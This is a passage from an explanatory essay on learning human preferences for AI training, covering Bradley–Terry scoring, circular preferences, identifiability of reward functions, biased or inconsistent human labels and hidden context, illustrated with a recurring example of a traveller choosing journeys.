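This condition is hard to check on a dataset of chatbot responses, where nearly every pair occurs once and the true odds are unknown. The paper therefore offers a second condition, on how the data was generated. If, for a given prompt, the winning and losing responses come independently from two separate pools, then scores always exist. A response's score is the logarithm of its share of the winners divided by its share of the losers, so one that makes up 30% of the winners and 10% of the losers scores log 3, or about 1.1. Conversely, any preferences that scores can represent could have come from two such pools, though they need not have.

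Pukdee and colleagues therefore warn that the Bradley–Terry model may not suit pairs that some developers make by editing a bad response into a good one, since the editing makes the two responses dependent. Scores may still exist for such data. Independence also doesn't ensure that the scores are meaningful. Developers can guarantee it, they point out, by using one generator for good responses and another for bad ones. If every winner comes from a strong chatbot and every loser from a weak one, the scores will exist, but they will measure how much likelier the strong chatbot is than the weak one to write a given response. Those scores match a person's preferences only if the person reliably prefers what the strong chatbot writes.

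Real preferences will often fail the condition, at least slightly, so it matters what the fit does then. The paper proves that the expected loss is equal to a constant plus a sum over all the pairs in the data. For each pair, the sum contains the distance between the true choice probability p and the model's probability q, multiplied by how often that pair occurs. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

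p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If some set of scores reproduces the true probabilities exactly, the fit recovers those probabilities for the pairs that people compared, given enough data. If no such scores exist, the fit converges on the closest Bradley–Terry model, with more weight given to the pairs that people compared more often.

As a result, the scores depend partly on which questions the analyst chose to ask. Suppose Ines's choice rates stay fixed at 73%, 73% and 60%, and she compares A with B and B with C 100 times each. Only the number of times she compares A with C changes.

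| Comparisons of A with C | Predicted: A over B | Predicted: B over C | Predicted: A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| 100 | 61% | 61% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 56% | 62% |

The gap between neighbouring scores is 0.99 in the first row and 0.24 in the last. An analyst who saw only the scores might conclude that Ines cares about four times as much about the difference between A and B in the first row as in the last, although her preferences are identical in both. In RLHF, people usually compare responses written by the system being trained. When the system changes, so does the mix of pairs, and the fitted scores can change even if nobody's preferences have.

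The researchers confirmed the theorem in a simulation with 16 items and known scores. They trained a small neural network on choices that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and then on choices they had distorted without changing the closest Bradley–Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, the network came close to the same scores in both cases, but its predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the undistorted choices and 6.6 for the distorted ones. For the distorted choices, a sixteenfold increase in data, from 8,192 comparisons to 131,072, had reduced the average error only from 8.1 points to 6.6. The rest of the paper deals with how fast the fit improves, which depends on how clear the preferences are and how well the comparisons link the outcomes to one another.

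### Vanilla, chocolate and mint

Suppose Ines prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to mint, and mint to vanilla, and that she never hesitates. Like her circular preferences among journeys, these fit no set of scores, so any utility function must contradict at least one of them.

One approach comes from the mathematics of flows. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, treat each comparison as an arrow between two outcomes, with a number for the strength of the preference. Any set of arrows splits in exactly one way into two parts. One part comes entirely from differences between scores, and the other only circulates, so that as much flows into each outcome as flows out of it. This is the Hodge decomposition. The scores in the first part are the ones that minimise

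Σ w_ij (s_i − s_j − Y_ij)²,

where Y_ij is the strength of the preference for i over j, and w_ij is the number of times it came up. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, which a computer can solve quickly even for a large number of outcomes.

Ines's three judgments about the flavours are entirely circular, so the flavours get equal scores, as in a Bradley–Terry fit, and the circular part contains all three judgments. Her preferences about the journeys are only partly circular. In log odds, their strengths are 0.99 for A over B, 0.99 for B over C, and 0.41 for A over C. The score part puts neighbouring journeys 0.47 apart, almost exactly as the Bradley–Terry fit does. The circular part has a strength of 0.53 on every pair and accounts for 39% of the sum of squared strengths.

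Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting this leftover alongside any ranking, as a "certificate of reliability". A small leftover means the scores describe the comparisons well, and a large one means no ranking does. The method also separates inconsistencies within groups of three items from those that appear only in longer loops. In one of the paper's examples, food lovers might have no consistent order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first. The ranking would then be reliable between the two groups but not within them, which is more useful to know than a single accuracy figure.

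The other approach is to find the order that contradicts the fewest judgments. The order vanilla, chocolate, mint contradicts only one, the preference for mint over vanilla. But chocolate, mint, vanilla also contradicts only one, and so does mint, vanilla, chocolate, so the judgments don't favour any of the three. The repair procedure proposed in the LessWrong post *Turning some inconsistent preferences into consistent ones* has the same problem, since it often has more than one result.

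This order is also hard to compute. In *HodgeRank on Random Graphs* (Yao, 2011), the two problems look nearly identical, but the least-squares version uses the difference between two scores, while the fewest-contradictions version uses only the sign of that difference. Using only the sign makes the problem NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of outcomes grows. Trying every order of 20 flavours would mean checking about 2.4 quintillion of them. Shortcuts exist, but none is reliable for thousands of outcomes.

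Which approach is better depends on why the circle is there. If Ines misread one of the questions, the fewest-contradictions order keeps her two real preferences, provided that it reverses the right answer. But Garagnani's data showed that circles aren't always errors, and Jiang and colleagues point out that even one person can produce them by using several criteria. Suppose Ines ranks the flavours vanilla, chocolate, mint for taste; chocolate, mint, vanilla for price; and mint, vanilla, chocolate for lightness. If she always takes whichever flavour wins on two of the three, her answers will form a circle even though she has made no mistake. Calling the flavours equal avoids inventing a favourite for her, but it misdescribes her as indifferent, and an AI system that used those scores could choose her ice cream on some other ground, such as what was easiest to fetch. It is often sensible to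 show her the circle and ask her about it.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead keep both parts in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. Their reward model gives each response an ordinary score and a set of coordinates. It predicts a choice from the difference in scores plus a term, computed from the coordinates, that can represent circular preferences. An earlier model used only coordinates. The paper proves that, for any fixed number of coordinates, such a model can't represent some circles together with an outcome that beats every member. If Ines liked pistachio better than all three of the other flavours, a separate score could easily express that.

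A model with circular preferences may have no best response, so training has to change too. The researchers look for a system whose responses would be preferred at least half the time over those of any other system. For vanilla, chocolate and mint, that system serves each flavour a third of the time. They train mostly on the scores at first and add the circular part later.

When built on one small language model, the combined model improved on the ordinary kind by a modest 1.23% on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. It did particularly well on questions with several equally good answers. Ties like these are different from circular preferences, so the result is little evidence of how much of what people want is truly circular.

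### A small experiment with flawed answers

Kirchner tested the procedure on a simulated person choosing between items with a known order. A small neural network learned from the choices by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss. When the choices were perfectly consistent, the loss fell almost to zero after 20,000 training steps, and the utilities rose by roughly the same amount from each item to the next. When Kirchner made 10% of the choices random, the network still recovered the right order. When the choices contained a loop, it recovered a reasonable approximation, with the utilities closer together near the loop.

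The choices can't have caused the even spacing in the first test. If a person never wavers, the data contain only the order of the outcomes, and doubling all the scores always lowers the loss. Fang and colleagues note that, more generally, an outcome that wins every comparison gets an infinite score. Finite scores exist only if, however the outcomes are divided into two groups, some member of each group beats some member of the other. Analysts usually keep the scores finite by adding a penalty to the loss that grows with the square of each score. According to the slides for *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, this is equivalent to assuming in advance that scores are probably near zero. So if Ines always picks the direct train, the size of its lead depends on the penalty, or on when the analyst stopped the training, rather than on her choices.

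The second test shows how careless answers affect the results. If 10% of the answers are random and half of those are right by luck, the better item still wins 95% of the time. Better items therefore still have higher win totals, and the ranking stays correct. The spacing is less trustworthy because careless errors are equally frequent for all pairs, while Thurstone's errors are frequent for close pairs and rare for distant ones. A Bradley–Terry model that matched the 95% win rate between neighbouring items would predict 99.7% for items two places apart, where the true figure is still 95%.

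The closely spaced scores near the loop led Kirchner to suggest that wavering could replace the lotteries. But a person with firm circular preferences consistently prefers one outcome in each pair, and their scores are close only because no set of scores can reproduce all three answers. Someone who wavered could get the same scores. To distinguish the two cases, an analyst has to check whether the person's original answers were inconsistent within each pair or only across the three pairs.

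### Scores for outcomes that nobody has judged

An item-by-item fit gives each outcome its own score, as a chess rating list does for players. The Elo system, which chess federations use, applies the same method one game at a time. After each game, the winner's rating rises by a fixed multiple of one minus the predicted chance of that win, and the loser's falls by the same amount. An upset therefore changes both ratings much more than an expected result does.

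Suppose someone now offers Ines a sixth journey, a coach that costs €30 and takes five hours. She has not compared it with anything, so its score appears in no term of the loss, and any value fits her answers equally well. A rating list gives the coach the same default score as any new item. If that default is the average of her five scores, 1.5, the predicted chance that she takes the coach over the direct train is 18%.

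A function of features avoids this because the journeys share its weights. A straight-line fit to the five scores in Ines's original table gives approximately

u = 5.18 − 0.0124 × cost in euros − 0.641 × hours.

Under this function, an hour of her time is worth about €52. The coach has a utility of 1.6, and the function predicts that she would choose it over the night bus 86% of the time and over the direct train 31% of the time. Nobody has asked her about the coach, so these predictions rely on the two weights, which are based on her answers about the other journeys. In a real application, the analyst would fit the weights directly to her choices, using the same loss as before.

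Using the same feature weights for every journey can introduce errors even for journeys Ines has already judged. The function gives the lift 2.43 and the direct train 2.39, though she prefers the train about seven times in ten. Perhaps she dislikes four hours of conversation with a colleague, which neither cost nor hours can capture. A list with a separate rating for each journey would have got this pair right. Fang and colleagues review models that combine the two approaches by giving each outcome its own score and adding the contribution of its features. The model can then account for what is peculiar to a judged journey, and it scores a new one from its features alone. But the two parts can explain the same effect. If the lift always costs €15, its own score can include the whole effect of its price, so the analyst has to add a constraint to decide how much of that effect to attribute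 to the features.

A reward model for a chatbot replaces the two weights with a neural network that takes in the prompt and the response and computes a single score. The loss and the rule of observed minus predicted stay the same, but each correction now changes the network's weights instead of two entries in a list. A judgment about one answer therefore shifts the scores of all the answers that the network treats as similar, including ones that no one has written yet.

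## What do truthful comparisons leave undetermined?

Suppose Ines always answers sincerely and an analyst can ask her unlimited questions. The analyst may still be unable to learn some facts about her preferences, because two different utility functions can produce exactly the same answers. A quantity is identifiable if enough data would reveal it. More comparisons reduce random error, but they don't make a quantity identifiable.

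### Order and strength

An analyst is considering two utility functions for three of Ines's journeys:

| | Night bus | Lift | Direct train |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lift is halfway between the others | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The lift is nearly as good as the train | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

Both functions put the train first and the bus last, so they predict the same answer for each of the three pairs. If Ines always gives the same answer to the same pair, her answers show only how she ranks the journeys, which isn't enough to tell the functions apart. The difference between them matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose she can either take the lift or try for the train, with a 70% chance of getting a seat and a 30% chance of ending up on the night bus. Trying for the train has an expected utility of 0.7 under both functions, so she should try for it if the lift is worth 0.5, but take the lift if it is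 worth 0.9.

A booking assistant that has to weigh risks needs to know more than the order of the journeys. If its bookings never fail, the order is enough, because every function with that order gives the same best available journey.

Whitfill and Slocum use the same idea in their proof about comparisons within single questions. They imagine two people who agree on the better response to every question but disagree on which questions matter more. Both would give identical comparisons, so any method that relies on these comparisons must pick the same chatbot for both people, and it will be the wrong one for one of them. To see how often this matters, they asked labellers to choose between two versions of a chatbot that differed on only three questions. A method that used the labellers' choices on each question found the version they preferred 83% of the time, against 90% for a method that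 used the prices they put on each improvement. The two methods agreed in 353 of 401 cases, so ignoring the strength of preferences usually did no harm. In the other 48, the method based on choices found the right version 33% of the time, against 92% for the method based on prices.

### Reading strength from hesitation

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an analyst can infer how strongly Ines prefers one option to another from how often she picks it. If she picks A over B with probability p, the gap between their scores is log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose she takes the lift over the night bus 90% of the time, and the direct train over the lift 60% of the time. The gaps are 2.20 and 0.41, which puts the lift's score 84% of the way from the bus's to the train's. The analyst would predict that she turns down the gamble on the full train, although nobody has ever offered her a gamble. If the two percentages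 were swapped, the lift would be only 16% of the way up, and the analyst would predict that she gambles.

This works only if wavering depends solely on the gap in utility between the two options. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) makes this assumption explicit by distinguishing which option a person prefers, how strongly they prefer it, and how easy the options are to compare. In its model, one utility function captures all three, so a larger gap means a stronger preference and fewer mistakes.

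The earlier example of the spelling mistake and the medical advice contradicts this assumption, and so does a choice between $10 and $9. If people take the $10 in 999 choices out of 1,000, the gap is 6.9, about three times the gap between the lift and the night bus. Yet hardly anyone would say that an extra dollar matters three times as much as avoiding a night on a bus. The choice is easy because $10 is better than $9 in every way that matters, and the size of the difference has little to do with it.

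Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, build this into a model. The ease of comparing x and y increases with

|v_x − v_y| / d(x, y),

where v is an option's value and d measures how different the two options are across their features. One of their examples involves phone plans. Plan X costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte, and plan Y costs $10.95 plus $4.45. For someone who uses three gigabytes, X is $2.95 cheaper, and that person will see this almost at once. A third plan costs $32 plus $1.60 per gigabyte. It would cost this person $12.50 more than Y, but they might well hesitate, because they have to weigh a higher fixed fee against cheaper data. A Bradley–Terry model would conclude that they care more about the $2.95 than the $12.50.

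The researchers tested the idea on choices between goods with several attributes, lotteries, and payments at different dates. When people faced the same problem again, they were 15 percentage points more likely to change their answer if the trade-offs were the hardest than if they were the easiest. How close the options were in value couldn't fully explain this difference.

Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, suggests that differences between people could explain some apparent evidence of hard comparisons. Researchers usually pool choices from many people, so if 60% of the choices go to one snack, everyone may be wavering, or 60% of people may always choose it. In one experiment, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. If only utility gaps mattered, the last figure would have to be at least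 84%. It may be lower because chocolate is hard to compare with fruit, but the same figures could also result if 39% of people always put fruit snacks first and nobody ever wavered. In both datasets that Si examined, differences between people explained the choices better than hard comparisons did.

Differences in taste between people can't explain why one person changes their own answer, so this objection doesn't apply to Shubatt and Yang's result on repeated problems. Si's explanation also raises a problem for a reward model fitted to many people's choices. The model would treat the 61% as a weak preference for KitKat, even if everyone had a firm preference one way or the other.

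### Rewards that no comparison can tell apart

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each step. The value of a sequence of steps is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number below one. People compare whole sequences, so the analyst has to infer the reward for each step from those comparisons. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which reward functions would remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data.

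One source of ambiguity is potential shaping. Give every situation s a credit Φ(s), and whenever the system moves from s to s′, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. If Lyon has a credit of 5, Ines's reward rises by almost 5 when she arrives there and falls by 5 when she leaves. Over a whole course of events, everything cancels except the credit of the starting point:

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀).

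All journeys from the same starting point therefore change in value by the same amount, so comparisons between them stay the same. An analyst couldn't tell from those comparisons whether Ines enjoys arriving in Lyon and dislikes leaving it, or doesn't care about Lyon at all.

How much remains undetermined depends on what people compare:

| What people compare | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
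| Clips of any length, with Bradley–Terry noise | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Whole courses of events, with Bradley–Terry noise | Credits that cancel; rewards for steps that never come up |
| Lotteries over whole courses of events, without noise | The same, plus the unit of the scale |
| Whole courses of events, without noise | At least as much as for lotteries |
| Clips of any length, without noise | Rewards for impossible steps and the unit; in some environments, strengths too |

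Comparing clips reveals more than comparing whole courses of events, because a clip can start in Lyon and show only the departure. But the theorem allows clips of a single step and even empty clips, and comparing a step with an empty clip amounts to asking whether the step is better than nothing.

Noisy answers also contain information that perfect ones lack about how strong each preference is. Skalse and colleagues stress that recovering it depends on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times. The careless errors in Kirchner's simulation would reveal nothing about strength because they were equally common on every pair.

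Even without noise, comparisons between combinations of outcomes can reveal the strength of preferences. Suppose Ines makes the trip home twice. Ignoring discounting, taking the train once and the bus once is worth 1. Taking the lift both times is also worth 1 if the lift is halfway between the bus and the train, but 1.8 if the lift is nearly as good as the train. Asking her to compare these two combinations would therefore distinguish the two functions without a lottery or hesitation. But this assumes, as reinforcement learning does, that the values of the two trips add up.

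Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how someone uses the reward function. If a developer wants a system that does as well as possible in the same environment, cancelling credits and the choice of unit are harmless because neither changes which plan is best. Most kinds of data are good enough for this purpose, but noiseless comparisons may not be when actions have uncertain results, as with the train that is often full. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* gives a way to measure how much performance a system could lose when several reward functions fit the feedback equally well.

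A new environment is riskier because it may allow steps that were impossible in the old one, and the comparisons didn't constrain the rewards for those steps. Demonstrations leave even more undetermined. Suppose Ines often books a train on which half the passengers get a window seat. Her bookings show at most what a booking is worth to her on average. That average could be 1 because she values both kinds of seat at 1, or because a window seat is worth 3 to her and an aisle seat −1. If the railway then gives only a tenth of passengers a window seat, a booking is worth 1 in the first case and −0.6 in the second. A direct comparison between the two seats would have shown whether she cares which one she gets. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function inferred from behaviour can be wrong in almost any way in a new environment.

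Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that none of this matters much for copying a person's behaviour, but it matters a great deal for learning their real preferences, as value learning requires. They add that any realistic model of how people choose will be at least slightly wrong, so results that assume a correct model describe the best case.

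### Predicting answers and recovering weights

With a limited number of comparisons, an analyst also needs to know how many are enough. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study this for a utility function that is a weighted sum of m features:

u(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x).

The analyst knows the features φ, which range from 0 to 1 and are things the person wants more of, such as cheapness and speed. The analyst doesn't know the weights w, except that none is negative and they add up to one.

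The paper distinguishes two goals. One is to predict which outcome the person truly prefers in new pairs from the same source. The other is to estimate the weights accurately. A goal counts as efficiently achievable if the number of comparisons needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the accuracy and confidence required.

| Goal | Pairs the learner is given, no noise | Pairs the learner is given, noisy answers | Pairs the learner chooses |
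|---|---|---|---|
| Predict new preferences | Yes | Yes, if the pairs are spread out enough | Yes, with limits on the noise |
| Recover the weights | Not for every source of pairs | Yes, if the noise has a suitable known form and the pairs vary enough | Yes, with or without noise |

Ines's journeys show how a learner can reach the first goal and miss the second. Suppose the analyst has only her answers to three comparisons: the direct train versus the flight, the lift versus the train with two changes, and the lift versus the night bus. In each pair, one journey is both cheaper and faster, so she picks it whether an hour of her time is worth €5 or €500 to her. A model with any positive weights on saving money and saving time predicts all such pairs correctly, so its accuracy on held-out pairs of this kind would be 100%. But her answers don't determine whether she would pay €55 more for the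 direct train to arrive an hour earlier than with the lift.

Ge and colleagues' proof uses pairs in which one outcome is better on every feature. The answers are then the same for all possible weights, so no algorithm can recover the weights from any number of these comparisons. The theorem doesn't rule out learning the weights from better pairs. Pairs with varied trade-offs gradually eliminate the wrong weights, but a learner that doesn't choose its comparisons has no guarantee of getting such pairs. Features that always rise and fall together cause a similar problem.

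Prediction is much easier without noise, taking on the order of (m + log(1/δ))/ε comparisons to get the error rate below ε with probability 1 − δ. With Bradley–Terry or Thurstone noise, no method is efficient for every source of pairs. The proof uses a source that keeps supplying the same nearly tied pair, so the answers are almost coin flips. The paper's measure counts a wrong prediction about a near tie like any other error, but such a mistake does the person very little harm, so the result is less serious than it sounds. If the pairs are spread out enough that near ties are rare, prediction becomes efficient again.

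Noise can also help with recovering the weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, had already proved that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual fit to n comparisons satisfies

√((ŵ − w)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w)) ≤ C √((m + log(1/δ)) / n),

where ŵ is the estimate, C is a constant, and Σ summarises how the features differed within the pairs. The left side measures error only in directions in which the pairs differed. If both journeys in every pair were equally comfortable, the weight on comfort could be anything. If the pairs differ enough in every direction, the bound applies to the weights themselves. Ge and colleagues extend this result to a wider class of noise.

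The two papers reach opposite conclusions because under Bradley–Terry noise, each frequency reveals a quantity and not just a direction. Suppose Ines takes the direct train over the flight 78% of the time, and the lift over the night bus 93% of the time. The train saves €50 and one hour, and the lift saves €5 and four hours. With a as the weight on a euro and b as the weight on an hour, the log odds give two equations:

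50a + b = 1.27

5a + 4b = 2.59

The solution is a = 0.0127 and b = 0.63, so an hour is worth about €50 to her. If she had picked the better journey every time, any positive weights would have fitted.

But this solution depends on the assumption that the $10 and $9 example contradicts. In these pairs, one journey is better on both features, which Shubatt and Yang say makes options easiest to compare. People will hardly waver between them, and any wavering that remains may have little to do with the weights. The positive theorem is correct, but it helps least with these pairs, where it is most needed.

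Even good estimates in the directions that the pairs cover may lead to bad decisions. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which choosing the option with the highest fitted score does worse than choosing the best one by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. To address this, they lower each score by an amount that reflects its uncertainty, so that the system avoids options that the comparisons barely cover.

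### Choosing the questions

A learner that can choose its questions can test the trade-offs it needs. Suppose an hour is worth somewhere between €0 and €128 to Ines. The analyst offers her a journey that is an hour faster and costs €64 more. If she takes it, the analyst next tries €96, and if not, €32. Seven truthful answers narrow the range to a width of €1.

Ge and colleagues estimate each weight in turn. They keep track of the set of weights that fit all the answers so far, and construct each question to cut this set roughly in half. With m weights and no noise, getting within ε of the true weights takes on the order of m log(√m/ε) questions, so halving the error takes only about one more question per weight.

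When answers are noisy, the algorithm repeats each question and takes the majority answer. If there is no clear majority, the person must be close to indifferent, so the weights are near the dividing line. The number of repetitions grows with 1/(p₀ − ½)², where p₀ is the chance of a correct answer at the edge of the target range. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the total is still polynomial, but it can be huge. With two features, a target error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, three different questions are enough, but the proof's conservative formula gives more than 20,000 repetitions of each. One reason is that the paper's standard noise is large for utilities between 0 and 1, so even the best possible outcome would beat the worst only 73% of the time.

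The paper's conclusion that choosing the questions requires far fewer answers than Zhu and colleagues' bound rests on a mistake in calculating 1/(p₀ − ½)². For small errors, that quantity is about 16(m − 1)/ε², so the number of answers grows at least as fast as in Zhu and colleagues' result for well-spread pairs. The real advantage of choosing the questions is that it guarantees informative pairs, which a learner may not get when it is given its comparisons.

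Ge and colleagues are only partly right that RLHF is closer to this setting than to the passive one. They point out that developers select the pairs before people judge them, but the algorithm also needs to construct outcomes with exact feature values. That is easy for an imaginary timetable but hard for two chatbot responses that should differ by set amounts in honesty and length. Zhu and colleagues suggest a more practical method, looking for the pair whose feature differences the earlier comparisons cover least, which a developer could do with existing responses.

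Repeating a question also helps only if the errors are independent. Ines would remember her previous answer, and if she underestimates how tiring a night bus is, she will probably underestimate it every time.

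## When do choices misstate what a person prefers?

Suppose Ines always underestimates how tiring the night bus is. If she judged it correctly, the direct train would have a utility of 3.0 and the night bus 0.0, and she would take the train 95% of the time. Instead, she values the bus at 2.0 and takes the train only 73% of the time. An analyst who fits the Bradley–Terry model to these choices will estimate a utility gap of about 1.0 instead of 3.0, however many choices she makes.

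### Errors that don't cancel out

The Bradley–Terry model allows for errors, but only for errors that are equally likely to favour either option. Researchers often write it with an extra number, β, for how consistently a person picks the better option:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(u_A − u_B)).

A small β describes someone who wavers a lot. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that developers usually apply the same β to everyone and every question, although people's errors depend on the question. In their example from psychology, people read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most then say that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist activist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Lowering β doesn't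 help here because it moves the predicted share of correct answers down towards 50%, and the actual share is below 50%.

Asking people the same question again can show only how much they waver. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same chatbot responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Wavering alone could explain this rate, because someone who picks a given response 80% of the time will make the same choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of repeats.

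Inconsistent answers may also be biased in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied ratings from 0 to 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two similar requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls. People who were less consistent than the median gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from the scale itself, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that working conditions may have a similar effect by shifting a person's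 state, and with it their choices, for a sustained period.

Asking people to explain their choices is a weak check on whether those choices reflect their preferences. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between chatbot responses and then justify each choice. The page showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it 200 times, and 91% of the time they didn't object. This suggests that people can defend a choice they never made, though it doesn't show that their original choices were wrong.

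Wu also reversed 30% of the labels in a dataset before training a reward model. The model's preference changed on 23% of pairs when the reversed labels were the most clear-cut ones, and on 40% when they were the closest calls. The damage therefore depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. It is also easy to miss, since reversing a random 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

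### Two ways to judge a clip

Some choices look like errors only because the analyst has misunderstood how people answer. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Suppose Ines compares two clips that begin on a station platform. In one, she drinks a coffee in a café while the last train home leaves. In the other, she runs through the rain and catches the train. If drinking the coffee has a reward of 2 and running in the rain has a reward of −1, the first clip has the higher total. Ines prefers the second because it gets her home. An analyst who assumes that she adds up the rewards in each clip would conclude that she likes running in the rain more than drinking coffee.

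Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best available behaviour. When actions have certain results,

regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the reward still to come if the person acts as well as possible from then on. Suppose 10 is still to come if Ines catches the train, and 2 if she misses it. Running is worth −1 + 10 = 9 and the coffee is worth 2 + 2 = 4. The best available total is 9, so running has a regret of 0 and the coffee a regret of 5. When results depend on luck, the regret account judges the decision and ignores how it turned out, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

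To test the two accounts, the researchers taught online workers a delivery game. A van moved around a ten-by-ten grid, paying $1 or $2 per move depending on the road surface. It earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. The grid also had coins to collect and roadblocks to avoid. Because the researchers had set these amounts, they knew the true reward function, which they could not have known for preferences about real journeys. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

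On held-out answers, the regret account had an average loss of 0.57 and the reward account 0.62, against 0.69 for guessing. The regret account typically gave people's actual answers a 57% chance, and the reward account gave them 54%. Regret fits better, but neither account predicts individual answers well. More direct evidence against the reward account, which ignores where the van ends up, came from pairs with the same difference in total reward. Among those pairs, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed.

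The choice of account also affected what the system learned. With sets of roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret account led to near-optimal driving more often than the reward account. With larger sets, both always did, but the reward account did so only because the researchers had collected extra pairs to help it. Without those pairs, the reward account led to worse driving than random moves.

Choices between clips of equal length can't show whether moving is good or bad in itself. Adding $2 to the reward for every move raises both clips' totals by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. But if each move used to cost $1, it now earns $1, and the best plan is to drive around forever without delivering anything. Regret avoids this problem because it accounts for what happens after the clip ends.

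The regret account assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less plausible in unfamiliar tasks. The two accounts rarely differ for chatbots, because people usually compare single complete responses, but they could differ a lot for AI agents that work through a long series of steps.

### Changing people's answers to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) kept the assumed model and tried to change how people answer. They used the same kind of delivery game and compared each group with a control group.

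| What the researchers changed | People per group | Answers moved towards the reward account? | Answers moved towards the regret account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's total reward or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game and tested people in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

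The rewording was small. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Most of the changes also led to better reward functions. The main exception was teaching people to calculate total reward. Their answers fitted the reward account closely, but the resulting reward functions were comparatively poor. The researchers attribute this to the same limitation, that the reward account cannot fully determine the reward.

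Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider how much each clip had improved the van's prospects, including through luck. But the only significant shift was towards the regret account, which leaves luck out.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how people express their preferences. They could check the results because they had taught participants the true reward function. Developers who collect judgments about chatbots can't check their results this way. If they train people to answer as the model assumes, the model will fit their answers better even if it is no better a guide to what they want. Ines may sincerely choose the coffee if an analyst asks her which clip has better immediate outcomes, and the analyst will never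 learn that she wanted to get home.

### Facts missing from the data

Even when the analyst understands the question correctly, the answer may depend on something nobody recorded. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this hidden context. It could be the day of the week, the person's mood, the instructions they received or, in pooled data, who they are.

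If people compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit provably ranks the options by their average chance of beating the others. This gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it. Suppose five judges compare three journeys Ines could take. Three judges have plenty of money and rank the direct train first, the lift second and the night bus third. The other two are short of money and rank by price, so they put the lift first, the bus second and the train third. The data don't record how much money anyone has. The fit ranks the lift first, with seven Borda points to the train's six, even though three of the five judges prefer the train.

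| | Beats the train | Beats the lift | Beats the bus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct train | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Lift | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Night bus | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most judges put the train first, and it beats each of the other journeys 60% of the time. But the lift has the higher average, so it gets the highest score. The fitted scores are 1.55 for the lift, 1.24 for the train and 0 for the bus. They predict that a judge will choose the lift over the train 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. The bus is nobody's first choice, but including it causes this error, because every judge prefers the lift to the bus and those wins raise the lift's total. If the judges had compared only the train and the lift, the train would have won. The same thing could happen with Ines as the only judge, if she were short of money two weeks in every five.

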